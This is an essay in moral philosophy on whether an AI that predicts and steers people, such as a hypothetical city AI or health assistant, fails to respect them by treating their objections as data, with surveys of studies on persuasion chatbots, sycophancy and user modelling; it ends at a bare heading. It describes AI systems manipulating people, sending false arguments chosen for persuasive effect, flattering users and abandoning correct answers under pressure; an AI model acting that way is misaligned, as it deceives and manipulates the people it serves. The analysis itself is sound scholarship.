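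In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018), Berislav Marušić and Stephen White use Strawson to explain how this could be so. They suggest that believing something about a person can be a way of relating to her, and that someone who takes the participant attitude will treat what she says differently from someone who merely observes her. Suppose the woman tells the assistant that she is going to run on Saturday. A friend might take her word for it, but the assistant enters her statement into its model, which gives her a 35% chance of going.

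She seems to have no grounds to demand a higher estimate. If people who say they will go running do so about a third of the time, 35% is the right estimate, and nobody owes her an inaccurate one. An accurate forecast also doesn't prevent anyone from relating to her as a person. A friend who doubts that she will go can still lend her shoes, ask on Sunday how it went, and be disappointed in her if she stayed in bed.

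Something does go wrong if people rely on the forecast instead of asking her what she intends. Even then, she can object only to being left out of a conversation about her own plans. The case that beliefs can wrong people is also strongest between partners and friends, who have special reason to trust each other, and a health app is probably not in that position. Prediction alone therefore seems a weak basis for her complaint, and what the system does with her objection is a better one.

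### Nudges as reasons

A nudge steers people by changing how choices are presented without taking any options away, as when an employer enrolls workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Critics often say that nudges bypass people's reasoning, but Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019) that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a part of the mind suited to respond to reasons of that kind. Workers may take the pension default as a recommendation, for example, and following a recommendation is often sensible. If Levy is right, refusing to nudge people can mean withholding good reasons from them.

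His argument applies quite well to message C. A sister's illness can be evidence about one's own risk, so the message gives the woman a reason to exercise, and a caring brother might have sent the same words. So we cannot identify managing by looking at the message or by asking whether it appeals to her reason.

But something can give a person a reason without anyone addressing her, as smoke does when it gives her a reason to leave a building. Levy's argument responds to the complaint that nudges bypass judgement, but not to the complaint that nobody answers the people being nudged, because a worker who objects to a default setting can get an answer only if somebody reads her letters.

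The assistant's reason for choosing C also matters. Her brother may well pick the argument most likely to move her, as anyone trying to persuade someone does, but he would drop it if he found out that it was false or that she couldn't bear it. The managing system chose C because it scored 60%, and it would have sent a catchy but irrelevant message instead if that had scored 61%.

### Tact, teaching and therapy

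A good teacher may see where a pupil's proof fails and say nothing, instead setting an exercise that will make the mistake obvious. She is predicting and steering him, and also hiding something from him. Strawson acknowledged that his two attitudes often mix in this way. He thought parents can't take either attitude in a pure form towards young children, so they have to compromise, gradually shifting towards full involvement as the children grow up. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary reactions to a patient with the aim of making that suspension less necessary.

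These relationships are supposed to reduce the need for management, as when a pupil learns to check his own proofs or a patient gets better. Perfect service has no such aim. After twenty years, the city AI might manage the resident more skilfully than ever, and she might be less able to do without it. An AI that prepared people to take over decisions from it would be less objectionable in this respect, even if it managed them a good deal in the meantime.

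The tactful host described at the start has no such excuse, because his cousins are grown men, but he is ready to answer to them. If one of them asks whether he got the bad seat because of the quarrel, the host can admit it and defend himself. A friend who tells you that your dreadful speech went well is also being tactful, but she is managing you, and her kindness works only if you don't find out. Most people forgive such lies, and some are grateful for them. They can safely do so because, if they do find out, they can ask the friend why she lied and she will have to answer.

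So purely managing a person for a moment does not have to deny their standing. Strawson's remark about only pretending to reason concerned a *wholly* objective attitude. The resident should aim her complaint at systems of that kind, where nobody treats any objection as a claim. The health assistant could harmlessly manipulate the timing of its reminders if the woman could complain about the practice to someone who would answer her.

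### The manager who demands nothing

Darwall's argument has a gap even for wholly objective systems. The argument is about what people like Bella have to assume when they make a demand, and a pure manager never makes one. It moves bus times, reorders lists of doctors and chooses words for their effects. It assumes nothing about anyone's authority in doing so, so Darwall cannot accuse it of contradicting itself.

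Darwall's account of his concepts makes the gap hard to close, because the pure manager is outside the circle they form. Khurana (2021), in *The struggle for recognition and the authority of the second person*, quotes his statement that "there is no way to break into this circle from outside it".

Perhaps no real system could manage people without ever addressing them. A city AI would have to charge fares and forbid smoking on buses. If it fines a man because he *owed* the fare, it relies on his being able to see that he owed it. A defender could reply that the fine is only a deterrent and that the system says "owed" only because the word improves payment rates. This defence is coherent, but it would be awkward for any government that wanted people to regard its fines as lawful. Most public systems would probably make real demands, backed by somebody's authority, and Darwall's argument would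 then apply to whoever claims that authority.

One could also accuse the manager of pretending, since words like "please" and "you should" influence people partly because they sound like one person addressing another. Hill (1994), in *Respect for Humanity*, writes that furious argument still leaves room for people to talk, while cold contempt is "a signal that conversation is over". A managing system can chat pleasantly for years, without any such signal, with someone who never learns that what she said was treated only as data. She would have good reason to feel deceived. But deceiving her is a different wrong from ignoring her standing, and a manager could avoid the deception by acting only through the timetable, without messages, or by stating on every message that it was selected for its effect.

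Khurana contrasts Darwall's approach with a tradition going back to Hegel, which asks how people come to recognise each other and answers that they struggle for recognition. The relation of master and slave is a failed outcome of this struggle because the recognition is one-sided. On a common reading of Hegel, the master is frustrated because he wants recognition but gets it only from someone whose opinion he has taught himself to discount. This may explain why human masters cannot be content with managing people. The city AI wants nothing from the resident, and if she struggled for recognition, she would only be giving it better data.

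A better reply is that a manager can wrong people without being inconsistent. A burglar who claims no right to the silver contradicts none of his own beliefs, but he still wrongs the householder. Likewise, the resident's standing does not depend on what the system presupposes. She and her neighbours make demands of one another every day and treat one another as having the authority to do so. From that standpoint, they can see that the system disregards this authority.

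This reply works only if people really have the standing they credit each other with. A defender of the system can fairly ask why the assumptions of those who make demands should bind something that makes none. To answer, the resident needs a basis for her standing other than the act of address. Kantians can offer the worth that Kant thought all persons have. If people have that worth, the pure manager mistreats them whether or not it speaks to them, as Berlin's conditional argument also implies. Kant would then explain why people have standing, and Darwall would explain that respecting it includes answering their demands.

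The burglar also knows what it is for the silver to belong to someone else, while the system may not. The people who installed the system do understand ownership. They send invoices, sue contractors and complain about their neighbours, so they cannot claim to be pure managers.

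## How AI systems model and steer people

Nobody has built the city AI, but a lot of ordinary software already predicts how people will respond and uses the prediction to decide what to show them. Shopping sites do this with products, delivery companies can do it with jobs, and researchers have done it with political arguments. These systems share a four-step loop, and a protest enters it at a particular point.

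### The loop

The loop starts with data about a person. A shopping site records what she searches for, what she buys and how long she looks at each page. A chat assistant has what she has typed and may keep notes from earlier conversations.

The system then builds a model that predicts her responses. A common approach is to treat her behaviour as the result of hidden traits and infer those traits from it. *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users* (2025) represents each user as a hidden state, from which a neural network generates her expected behaviour. *Prompt Tuning as User Inherent Profile Inference Machine* (2024) uses a language model to find the hidden profile that would make a user's recorded behaviour most likely. If she keeps buying luxury goods, the best-fitting profile may include a wealthy family, even if she has never told the company anything about her family.

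Next, the system chooses what to do. In the simplest version, it picks the output with the highest expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{y} P(y \mid a, x)\, s(y)$$

- $x$ is everything the system has recorded or inferred about the person.
- $A$ is the set of outputs the system could produce, and $a$ is one of them.
- $y$ is one way she might respond.
- $P(y \mid a, x)$ is the model's estimate of how likely she is to respond in that way to output $a$, given $x$.
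- $s(y)$ is the score that the designers have given that response.
- $\sum_y$ adds up the scores of all possible responses, each weighted by its probability. This gives the expected score of $a$.
- $\arg\max$ picks the output with the highest expected score, which is $a^*$.

The health assistant from earlier fits this formula. If the score is 1 when the woman exercises and 0 when she doesn't, each message's expected score is its predicted chance of getting her to exercise, so the assistant sends message C, the one about her sister.

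Finally, the system records what she does, adds it to $x$ and updates its predictions. Many systems also occasionally try a lower-scoring output to test whether its score is too low, which makes her the subject of a small experiment.

### Where a protest goes

When the woman tells the assistant to stop, her message becomes part of $x$ and can affect what the system does only by changing the probabilities. The designers might also give complaints a negative score, so that the system avoids messages likely to provoke them, but the formula would score discouraging a complaint the same as removing its cause. Even in perfect service, where $s(y)$ measures exactly how good each outcome is for the person, her protest is still only part of $x$.

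For her message to count as a claim, what the system does has to depend on whether she was entitled to object, regardless of the forecast. An engineer could add a check that runs before the scoring. If she has ruled out an output on a matter that is hers to decide, the check removes it from $A$, so the system can't choose it however high it would score. If the matter isn't hers alone, the system may still choose that output, but it has to give her its actual reason.

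A system that chooses all its outputs by the formula will choose its explanations that way too. An honest explanation therefore has to be produced without the formula, as a report of how the system reached its decision.

The engineer could instead include demands in the score by subtracting a large amount whenever the system ignores a valid one. This could pass the claim-or-data test if the amount depended on the woman's entitlement and not on how upset she was likely to be. But a city AI that added up these penalties would ignore one resident's demand if doing so kept two other residents' demands from being ignored. It would then overlook the first resident's own claim on it, just as interfering with Ann to protect Carl would overlook Ann's. Under either design, somebody also has to decide which demands are valid, and the formula doesn't help with that.

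### Recommenders, bosses and assistants

Three kinds of software run versions of this loop.

| Software | What it chooses | Typical score | What an objection usually changes | Is the steering designed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Products, videos or posts, and their order | Clicks, purchases, time spent | The forecast for similar items | Yes |
| Software that directs workers | Jobs, shifts, routes, bonuses | Work done, speed, cost | The worker's record, unless a manager reads the objection | Yes |
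| Chat assistants with memory | The words of a reply | Approval, mostly during training | The rest of the conversation, and perhaps the stored notes | Partly; much of it is a by-product of training |

Recommender systems come closest to purely managing people, because they rarely demand anything of them. Users can ignore suggestions they don't like, and many are glad of the help.

Software that directs workers differs because a company also gives orders through it. Suppose a courier turns down a delivery because the road is flooded, and the app lowers her acceptance rate. A human dispatcher would probably have asked her why. If the company later cuts her hours because it thinks she *should* have accepted more jobs, it is holding her to account, not just predicting her behavior. Darwall's argument about what people assume when they make demands then applies to the company.

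Chat assistants usually don't calculate the formula while they talk to someone. The developers did most of the maximising earlier, in training. They typically collect people's choices between pairs of replies, train a "preference model" to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. The scores reflect the approval of many raters, not of the person now typing. If people tend to approve of being told they are right, training could make the assistant steer its users even if nobody decides that it should. A company can also steer users deliberately by instructing an assistant to persuade them.

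### How well the models predict people

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human choices (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Centaur*, 2024; revised as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Binz and colleagues built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It gave the choices of new participants a probability of about 64% on geometric average, against about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks (both figures are converted from the reported logarithmic scores). It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it also did well on tasks it had not seen, including one with a new cover story about magic carpets.

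Critics deny that this makes Centaur a theory of the mind. Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical doubts about what Centaur's success shows. They may be right, but that does little to protect the resident, since a manager only has to predict her. It matters more that Centaur's data come from laboratory tasks such as choosing between two slot machines, which are very different from choosing a doctor.

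Attempts to model particular people have had mixed results. In this research, a digital twin is a language model that is given a lot of information about one person and answers questions in their place. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked the same questions twice. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins' answers correlated only weakly with the real people's answers (0.20 on average) and were modestly more accurate than those of a language model that knew nothing about the person.

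These findings are compatible. If 70% of people would answer a question with "yes", a system that always guesses "yes" will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individuals. A system can therefore be highly accurate overall and still have a poor grasp of how people differ, which it would need to understand to find the right doctor for a particular resident.

Chat assistants also infer things about their users without being asked. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls these inferences the "user model". In one deliberately artificial test, a user mentions liking the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the language model has to fill in the user's gender in an imaginary Wikipedia entry. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to read 13 such attributes, including education and trust in AI, from the internal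 activity of three small language models. The method can also change these "beliefs", and they affect which requests a model refuses. Two people could therefore send the same request and get different treatment because of guesses they haven't seen and so can't object to.

### Persuasion

The clearest use of the formula on people is an experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they had language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. For some of the conversations, they trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the formula, $A$ contained the drafts and $s(y)$ was the change in belief.

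Choosing replies in this way made open-source models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive on average. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, but commercial models gained only about 0.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points, despite widespread fears about it. Instructing the models to give facts and evidence worked better than the other strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values.

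In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

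In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or more than two a minute in a conversation of typical length. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

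A defender of these systems can say that they do address people, because they give reasons and people change their minds in response, as they might after talking to a well-informed friend. In the 2025 experiments, facts persuaded people more effectively than psychological techniques did, and fact-checking rated 81% of the AI's claims as more true than false. If the resident's complaint is that a machine bypassed her judgement, these experiments support it less than one might expect.

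In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The system that picked among 12 drafts did not score them for truth. It made the open-source models more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. It would send a false argument whenever that argument had the highest predicted effect, so it was using reasons to manage people.

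The other chatbots are harder to classify. The researchers told them to use facts because earlier work had shown that facts persuade, but no system scored each reply by its predicted effect before it was sent. Debaters and fundraisers also choose arguments for their effect, and we don't usually say that they deny anyone's standing. One difference is that their listeners normally know they are dealing with an advocate and can hold that person responsible for a lie.

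### Agreement

Sycophancy is a tendency to give users unwarranted agreement or flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises ELEPHANT, a test in which 11 language models protected users' self-image more often than human advisers did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of cases, the models sided with whichever party to a moral conflict was asking. If two neighbours each describe their quarrel to the same assistant and it tells each that he is right, it has not given either a serious answer.

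A sycophantic assistant also fails to treat objections as claims, though it gives way so easily that it may look like the opposite of the city AI. Treating an objection as a claim involves judging whether it is legitimate, and a system that yields to good and bad objections alike is responding to pressure instead. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The finished models abandoned correct answers at rates between 43% and 68%. These disputes were about facts, but the same problem would arise with demands.

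The standard explanation for why language models flatter users is that people reward agreement. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that when approval ratings favour affirmation, models learn to treat emotional support and endorsement as the same thing. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that made its models too flattering, the best known being the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

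Recent measurements by Yang and colleagues, taken at each stage of their models' training, complicate this. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic before developers trained them on people's preferences as at the end. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Most of the sycophancy seems to come from the text and example answers that developers choose for the earlier stages. The people who wrote or selected those examples may also have been trying to please users, so approval could still be an indirect cause, though this is a guess.

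*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, also found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings, much of it in cases where agreement was appropriate. Information about the user had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented person supposedly writing them. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in the worst case. A profile of someone else made little difference.

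Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. An assistant that behaves this way is least likely to reason with the people who hold their views most stubbornly, which is close to what Strawson meant by handling someone. This probably happens without anyone having planned it.

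### People who ask for directions

These experiments used volunteers or invented users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025 using software that protects users' privacy. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Other Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user in this sense.

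Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. Some users sent romantic messages the assistant had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

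The users had mostly asked for this. They wanted to know what to say or whether they were in the wrong, and they rarely pushed back against the answers. This makes the findings awkward for the resident's argument. If a man asks an assistant to write his break-up message and it does, he may be worse off even though nobody ignored a demand of his. Conversely, the resident might have accurate beliefs and live by her own values while the system files away her letters. She would count as empowered by this definition, although nobody answers to her. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for a user's, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering the user, but their objection is that the user may end up with values that aren't their own.

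The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was much lower when users had acted on the assistant's guidance and showed signs of regret, but it was above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. An assistant trained on these ratings could learn to produce more such conversations. But when the researchers used a standard preference model to choose among 32 candidate replies, it neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much.

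### The missing experiment

None of these researchers tested how a system responds when people object to being persuaded. An experiment could have people tell a persuasive chatbot to stop, and vary how effective the chatbot predicts further persuasion would be. A chatbot that stopped only when it predicted failure would be treating the request as data about whether persuasion will work, though one that always stopped might just be following a commercial rule. The study of Claude conversations provides little evidence on this because so few users objected.

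The systems in these studies also fall well short of perfect service. Recommenders usually maximise clicks or sales, which are at best a rough guide to what is good for someone. Digital twins miss much of what makes a person different from others, the persuasive chatbots argued for positions that researchers had assigned to them, and sycophantic assistants tell people things that aren't true. Anyone with a complaint against one of these systems can therefore usually point to an error, a falsehood or a conflict of interest without mentioning her standing. Better engineering might remove all these grounds for complaint, but the resident would still have had no answer to her letter.

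## Why serving people perfectly may still fail to respect them

Leaving the resident's letter unanswered might wrong her even if she gets the right doctor, though many people would happily accept that exchange. Darwall helps to explain why by distinguishing between valuing a person's autonomy because it is good for her and recognising it as something she can demand.

### Broccoli

Darwall imagines a middle-aged woman who has moved back in with her parents. They urge her to eat her broccoli despite her protests. When she was three, they could give her protests little or no weight of their own and treat them mainly as a sign of how unpleasant dinner would be. Darwall thinks that now that she is an adult, her wishes count in themselves and should settle the matter.

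One explanation is that adults usually know what is good for them, and that making one's own choices matters more in an adult's life than in a small child's. Darwall grants this but sets it aside. The parents might allow for the value of their daughter's independence and still conclude that she will be better off eating the broccoli, even counting the nagging. Darwall says they would almost certainly be wrong. But even if they were right, he thinks their reasoning would involve "one or two thoughts too many", because they would be working out what is best for her when the decision was hers. Their main fault is failing to respect her authority.

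Darwall credits the legal philosopher Seanna Shiffrin with the related view that paternalism is wrong mainly because someone substitutes their own judgement for another person's, and less because they restrict her freedom for her own good. This helps explain cases in which nobody seems to restrict anything. If the parents secretly blend broccoli into their daughter's soup, she can still eat whatever she likes, but they have made a decision that belonged to her. The city AI does something similar when it reorders a list of doctors so that someone will pick the one it has chosen.

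Caring a great deal about autonomy would not fix the problem, for the same reason that protecting Carl did not answer Ann's claim. Even if the mother nags her daughter only to shame an aunt into no longer nagging a cousin, the daughter still has a complaint against her mother.

Darwall adds that people can demand to make their own choices only "within certain limits". The resident's doctor has a limited number of places. If the system moved the resident to make room for someone sicker, she may have had no authority to insist on staying, though she could still demand to know why it moved her. The broccoli case applies most directly to changes the system makes purely for her sake.

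### An adviser who is nearly always right

Joseph Raz's theory of authority provides a better defence of the AI than good intentions do. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify someone in subjecting her will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities are legitimate because of what they do for the people they direct.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the conditions an authority has to meet. Following its directives must help a person act on the reasons she already has better than she would using her own judgment. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for herself. She must also be able to know that the authority meets these conditions. If it does, its directive replaces at least some of her own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Star and Delmas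 (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, give the example of a speed limit. A driver who obeys the sign will probably do better in the long run than one who keeps working out what speed is safe.

Suppose the resident often has to choose between two treatments. On her own she picks the better one 70 times in 100, and an AI adviser picks it 95 times. If their mistakes are independent of each other, 100 choices turn out like this on average:

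| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident right** | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| **Resident wrong** | 28.5 | 1.5 |

They disagree 32 times, and the adviser is right in 28.5 of those cases, or about 89%. If she followed her own opinion whenever they disagreed, she would gain nothing from the advice. This is why Raz thinks a directive should replace a person's own assessment.

*Against Deference to Authority* disputes that step in the case of the state, arguing that an automatic but breakable habit of obedience is likely to have better results than setting one's own reasons aside. The same could be true here. If the resident can recognise two of the adviser's five mistakes, perhaps because it recommends a drug she is allergic to, she can follow it out of habit, overrule it in those two cases, and get 97 choices right. But this advantage shrinks as the adviser improves, and it would disappear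 if the adviser were perfect.

A perfect AI would therefore easily meet Raz's condition that following an authority helps people act better on their own reasons, but it might not meet his others. Placani uses the example of a yacht club that bans inflatable water toys from its marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the rule to the board, but a member for whom the decision was an important exercise of her autonomy might lose something that matters more than getting the rule right. Placani argues that people may be unable to compare these values, in which case they can't know whether the authority is legitimate. The resident would also need good grounds for believing that the AI was perfect, and its assurances wouldn't be enough.

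Even if the adviser meets every condition, Darwall would still say, as he did of the cooking expert, that it has no right to insist. If she ignores it and picks the worse treatment, she has been foolish, but she doesn't owe it an apology. If its score rose from 95 to 100, ignoring it would be more foolish, but she still wouldn't be answerable to it. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall agrees with Raz that a genuine authority's directives replace other reasons, but he thinks they do so because people are accountable for complying with them.

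*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) describes how the two philosophers argued over a similar case. Darwall argued that he might provide for his retirement best by treating a financial expert's instructions as orders, but she would still have no standing to order him to save. In *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* (2010), Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority but denied that she passes his test, because once she has told Darwall which fund to choose and he believes her, he knows as well as she does which one to choose. Raz thinks directives do more when people need to coordinate, such as on which side of the road to drive.

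If this is the right way to apply Raz's theory, the theory gives the city AI less authority than it seems to. The system could have authority over which streets become one-way during a flood, because drivers need someone to settle the question. It would have much less over the resident's choice of doctor, since it could tell her which doctor was better and let her act on that.

Star and Delmas defend a bolder position. They suspect that people side with Darwall because hardly anyone knows what is best for another adult. If a teacher had complete knowledge of what was best for a student, and the student had good reason to believe this, they think she would have genuine authority over him. But they mean that he ought to follow her, "regardless of whether moral blame is an appropriate attitude" if he doesn't. The resident can agree that she ought to follow such a teacher and still deny that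 the teacher may hold her to it or act without asking her.

She can even quote Raz against the system. He holds that using power over people is an exercise of authority only if it includes "an appeal for compliance", and the system changed her doctor without appealing to her. Raz thinks someone could be justified in locking up people with a dangerous disease without having authority over them. The system might be justified in a similar way, but only by the good it does. Legitimate authorities usually have to answer people too. A court with the right to decide a case is still expected to hear both sides and give its reasons.

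### If being answered is good for people

A defender might reply that serving people perfectly already includes answering them. People like to get honest replies to their complaints, and living among others who give such replies may be an important part of a good life. If so, a system that was right about what is good for the residents would answer the resident's letter.

Darwall responds with what he calls Strawson's Point, that the good effects of holding someone responsible are the wrong kind of reason for doing so. If convicting a man would calm an angry city, that is a reason to want him convicted, but it doesn't show that he is guilty or that the court has the right to punish him. Star and Delmas quote Darwall's general principle, that a reason of the right kind "must justify the relevant attitude in its own terms". Darwall also applies this principle to Mill. If protecting certain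 supposed rights would do the most good, we have a reason to want people to have those rights, but it doesn't follow that they do.

In the same way, the good a reply would do the resident is a reason to send one, but sending it for that reason doesn't acknowledge that she was entitled to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reasons for respecting something do not depend on the goals of whoever respects it. The system, however, answers residents when doing so serves its goal of benefiting them. A widower who would forget the matter by lunchtime gets a soothing note instead, though he is just as entitled to an answer.

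There may also be benefits that the system can't produce by aiming at them. Darwall cites Adam Smith's observation that a resentful person mainly wants the offender to see that his victim "did not deserve to be treated in that manner". Someone who wants this from a neighbour won't get it from an apology recommended by the neighbour's lawyer, and she will feel cheated if she finds out about the lawyer. If being answered benefits the resident in this way, a reply that the system chose in order to benefit her won't provide that benefit.

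The defender can reply that if only genuine answers are good for people, then the best system for them gives genuine answers, and its designers should build it for the residents' sake. This seems right, and it may mean that perfect service is impossible as described, because a system that owed people no answers couldn't give them everything that was good for them. But the reply also makes the residents' entitlement depend on a finding about their welfare. If psychologists discovered that people were slightly better off with soothing notes, this argument for answering them would fail, though on Darwall's view they would be just as entitled to answers.

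Consequentialists, who think a practice is ultimately justified by its results, will say that Strawson's Point assumes what it needs to prove. Star and Delmas similarly complain that the point carries weight mainly with people who already accept that one must justify such practices from the inside. I think the point shows that wanting someone to have a right differs from her having it, but not that she has it.

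 Darwall himself leaves room for results, because the consequences of complying with a demand can help to determine whether it is legitimate.

### If nothing is left over

Welfarists hold that nothing matters morally except how well people's lives go. If the residents of two cities live equally good lives but only one city answers letters, a welfarist will say that nobody in the other city is worse off, so there is nothing to regret. She can also explain away the broccoli case. She can say that everyone has met interfering relatives who were usually wrong, so we still feel irritated when the example stipulates that the relatives are right.

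This probably explains some of the reaction. But if it explained all of it, people would stop objecting once someone had proved that he knows better, and often they don't. Suppose a man has been right for twenty years about which coats his wife will still like next winter. She knows this and often asks his advice. If he secretly exchanges the coat she bought for a better one, she can admit it is better and still be angry that he didn't ask. Welfarists can reply that such secrecy is bad for a marriage, and hence for the people in it. No example will force them to give up their view, because they can always look for another harm. But the wife's complaint is that the coat was hers to choose, and she may not think she has been harmed.

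Some welfarists identify a good life with getting what one wants. Darwall objects that people often want things that do little for their own welfare, such as a healthy planet long after they are dead. He conjectures that many utilitarians moved from pleasure to preferences because they felt that people should have a kind of "vote" on matters that concern them. If so, they were recognising a claim and describing it as a benefit. That would explain why giving people what they ask for seems more respectful than giving them what is good for them.

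The American psychologist B. F. Skinner rejected the idea of dignity more thoroughly in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). As a behaviourist, he explained what people do by their surroundings and the consequences of their past actions. He argued that these control people whether or not anyone plans it, so refusing to manage people only leaves the control to accident or to somebody else. By "dignity" he largely meant the credit people get for their behaviour, and he observed that they get less credit when the causes of the behaviour are obvious. For example, we admire a child less for tidying her room if we know that her father paid her.

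That is close to what Darwall calls appraisal respect, and the resident isn't asking for credit. Skinner's point that influence is inevitable is harder to dismiss. Some rule has to determine which doctor comes first on the list, even if it is only alphabetical order. But whoever arranges the list can still answer people who object to it. Skinner also wanted people to be able to put pressure on those who control them, which he called countercontrol, because he expected controllers to abuse their position otherwise. Perfect service involves no abuse, so it removes this reason for listening to protests, and Skinner's theory has no obvious replacement.

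Even if a system that serves people perfectly still fails to respect them, that failure may be small compared with the benefits. Darwall says in a note that one can read the requirement not to interfere with people's autonomy as one that other considerations may outweigh. If the system saved thousands of lives a year, residents might reasonably put up with many unanswered letters.

But a person whose claim is outweighed can still be owed a response. If you miss dinner with a friend because you stopped to help at a road accident, you did the right thing, but you still owe her an explanation. Explaining usually takes little effort, so the system's benefits could justify moving the resident against her will more easily than refusing to tell her why. To justify the refusal as well, a defender would have to show that answering letters would be very burdensome, which seems unlikely for most letters.

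### Agreeing to be managed

People might also authorise an AI to manage them. Star and Delmas compare two people who gather accurate information about you and then give you a life-changing instruction. One is a stranger who gathered it secretly, and the other is a lifestyle coach you hired to do this. Only the coach, it seems, could have authority over you. A follower of Darwall can explain this by your agreement with the coach. Star and Delmas think that Raz can explain it just as well, because you have good grounds for trusting the coach and none for trusting the stranger.

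If the stranger had excellent references, you would have good reason to take his advice, but he would still have no right to run your life. So the agreement seems to matter apart from the trust.

It may not give the coach much power, however. Darwall considers an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. He thinks the owner has no duty to obey it, and that hiring a person to stand by the bed and give the order would make no difference. A client can usually send a coach home. The clearest thing she has given him is permission to tell her what to do, and she can withdraw it.

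The resident would have much less to complain about if she had asked the system to choose her doctors. She could hardly object that it had chosen one, and if she asked why it had made the decision, it could truthfully reply that she had told it to. If the system relies on her permission because the decision is hers to hand over, it has recognised her authority and is no longer purely managing her.

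If a person who has let the system choose for her tells it to stop, and it carries on because it predicts that she will feel better next week, her permission never made any difference. How the system obtained the permission matters too. A system that can predict which wording gets people to agree could win almost everyone's consent, and that consent would be one more result of managing them. A city-wide vote wouldn't solve the problem either, since a majority cannot waive claims that belong to the people who voted against it.

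Some people have good reason to make their permission hard to withdraw. A gambler might ask a casino in January to turn him away for a year, however much he pleads. When the casino refuses him in March, it can truthfully tell him that it is doing so because he asked. He chose the subject and the period, and he knew roughly what he was giving up. Someone who promised to accept whatever an AI did to her, on any subject and for the rest of her life, could not know what she was giving up. A broader commitment is therefore a weaker justification for ignoring the person who made it when she later objects.

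Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) raises a different worry about consent. Hill describes a wife who defers to her husband about everything, including her clothes and their friends, and is happy because she believes serving her family is her proper role. He thinks she is servile because she fails to understand or take seriously her own equal moral rights, not because she does things for her husband. Someone who understands her rights can waive some of them for a good reason without being servile, as a resident does when she lets the system pick her doctor because she would rather be gardening. She is more like the wife in Hill's example if she thinks she has no business objecting to something so much cleverer than she is.

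It might seem patronising to tell contented people that they lack self-respect. Forbidding them to hand over their affairs would also override their choices for their own good, as the parents do with the broccoli. Hill's argument is therefore a better basis for criticising servility than for banning it. But it also helps show a limit of consent. When the resident waives her claim to choose a doctor, she uses her authority over the matter, so the waiver cannot make it true that she never had that authority.

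### Whether a cleverer AI makes adults into children

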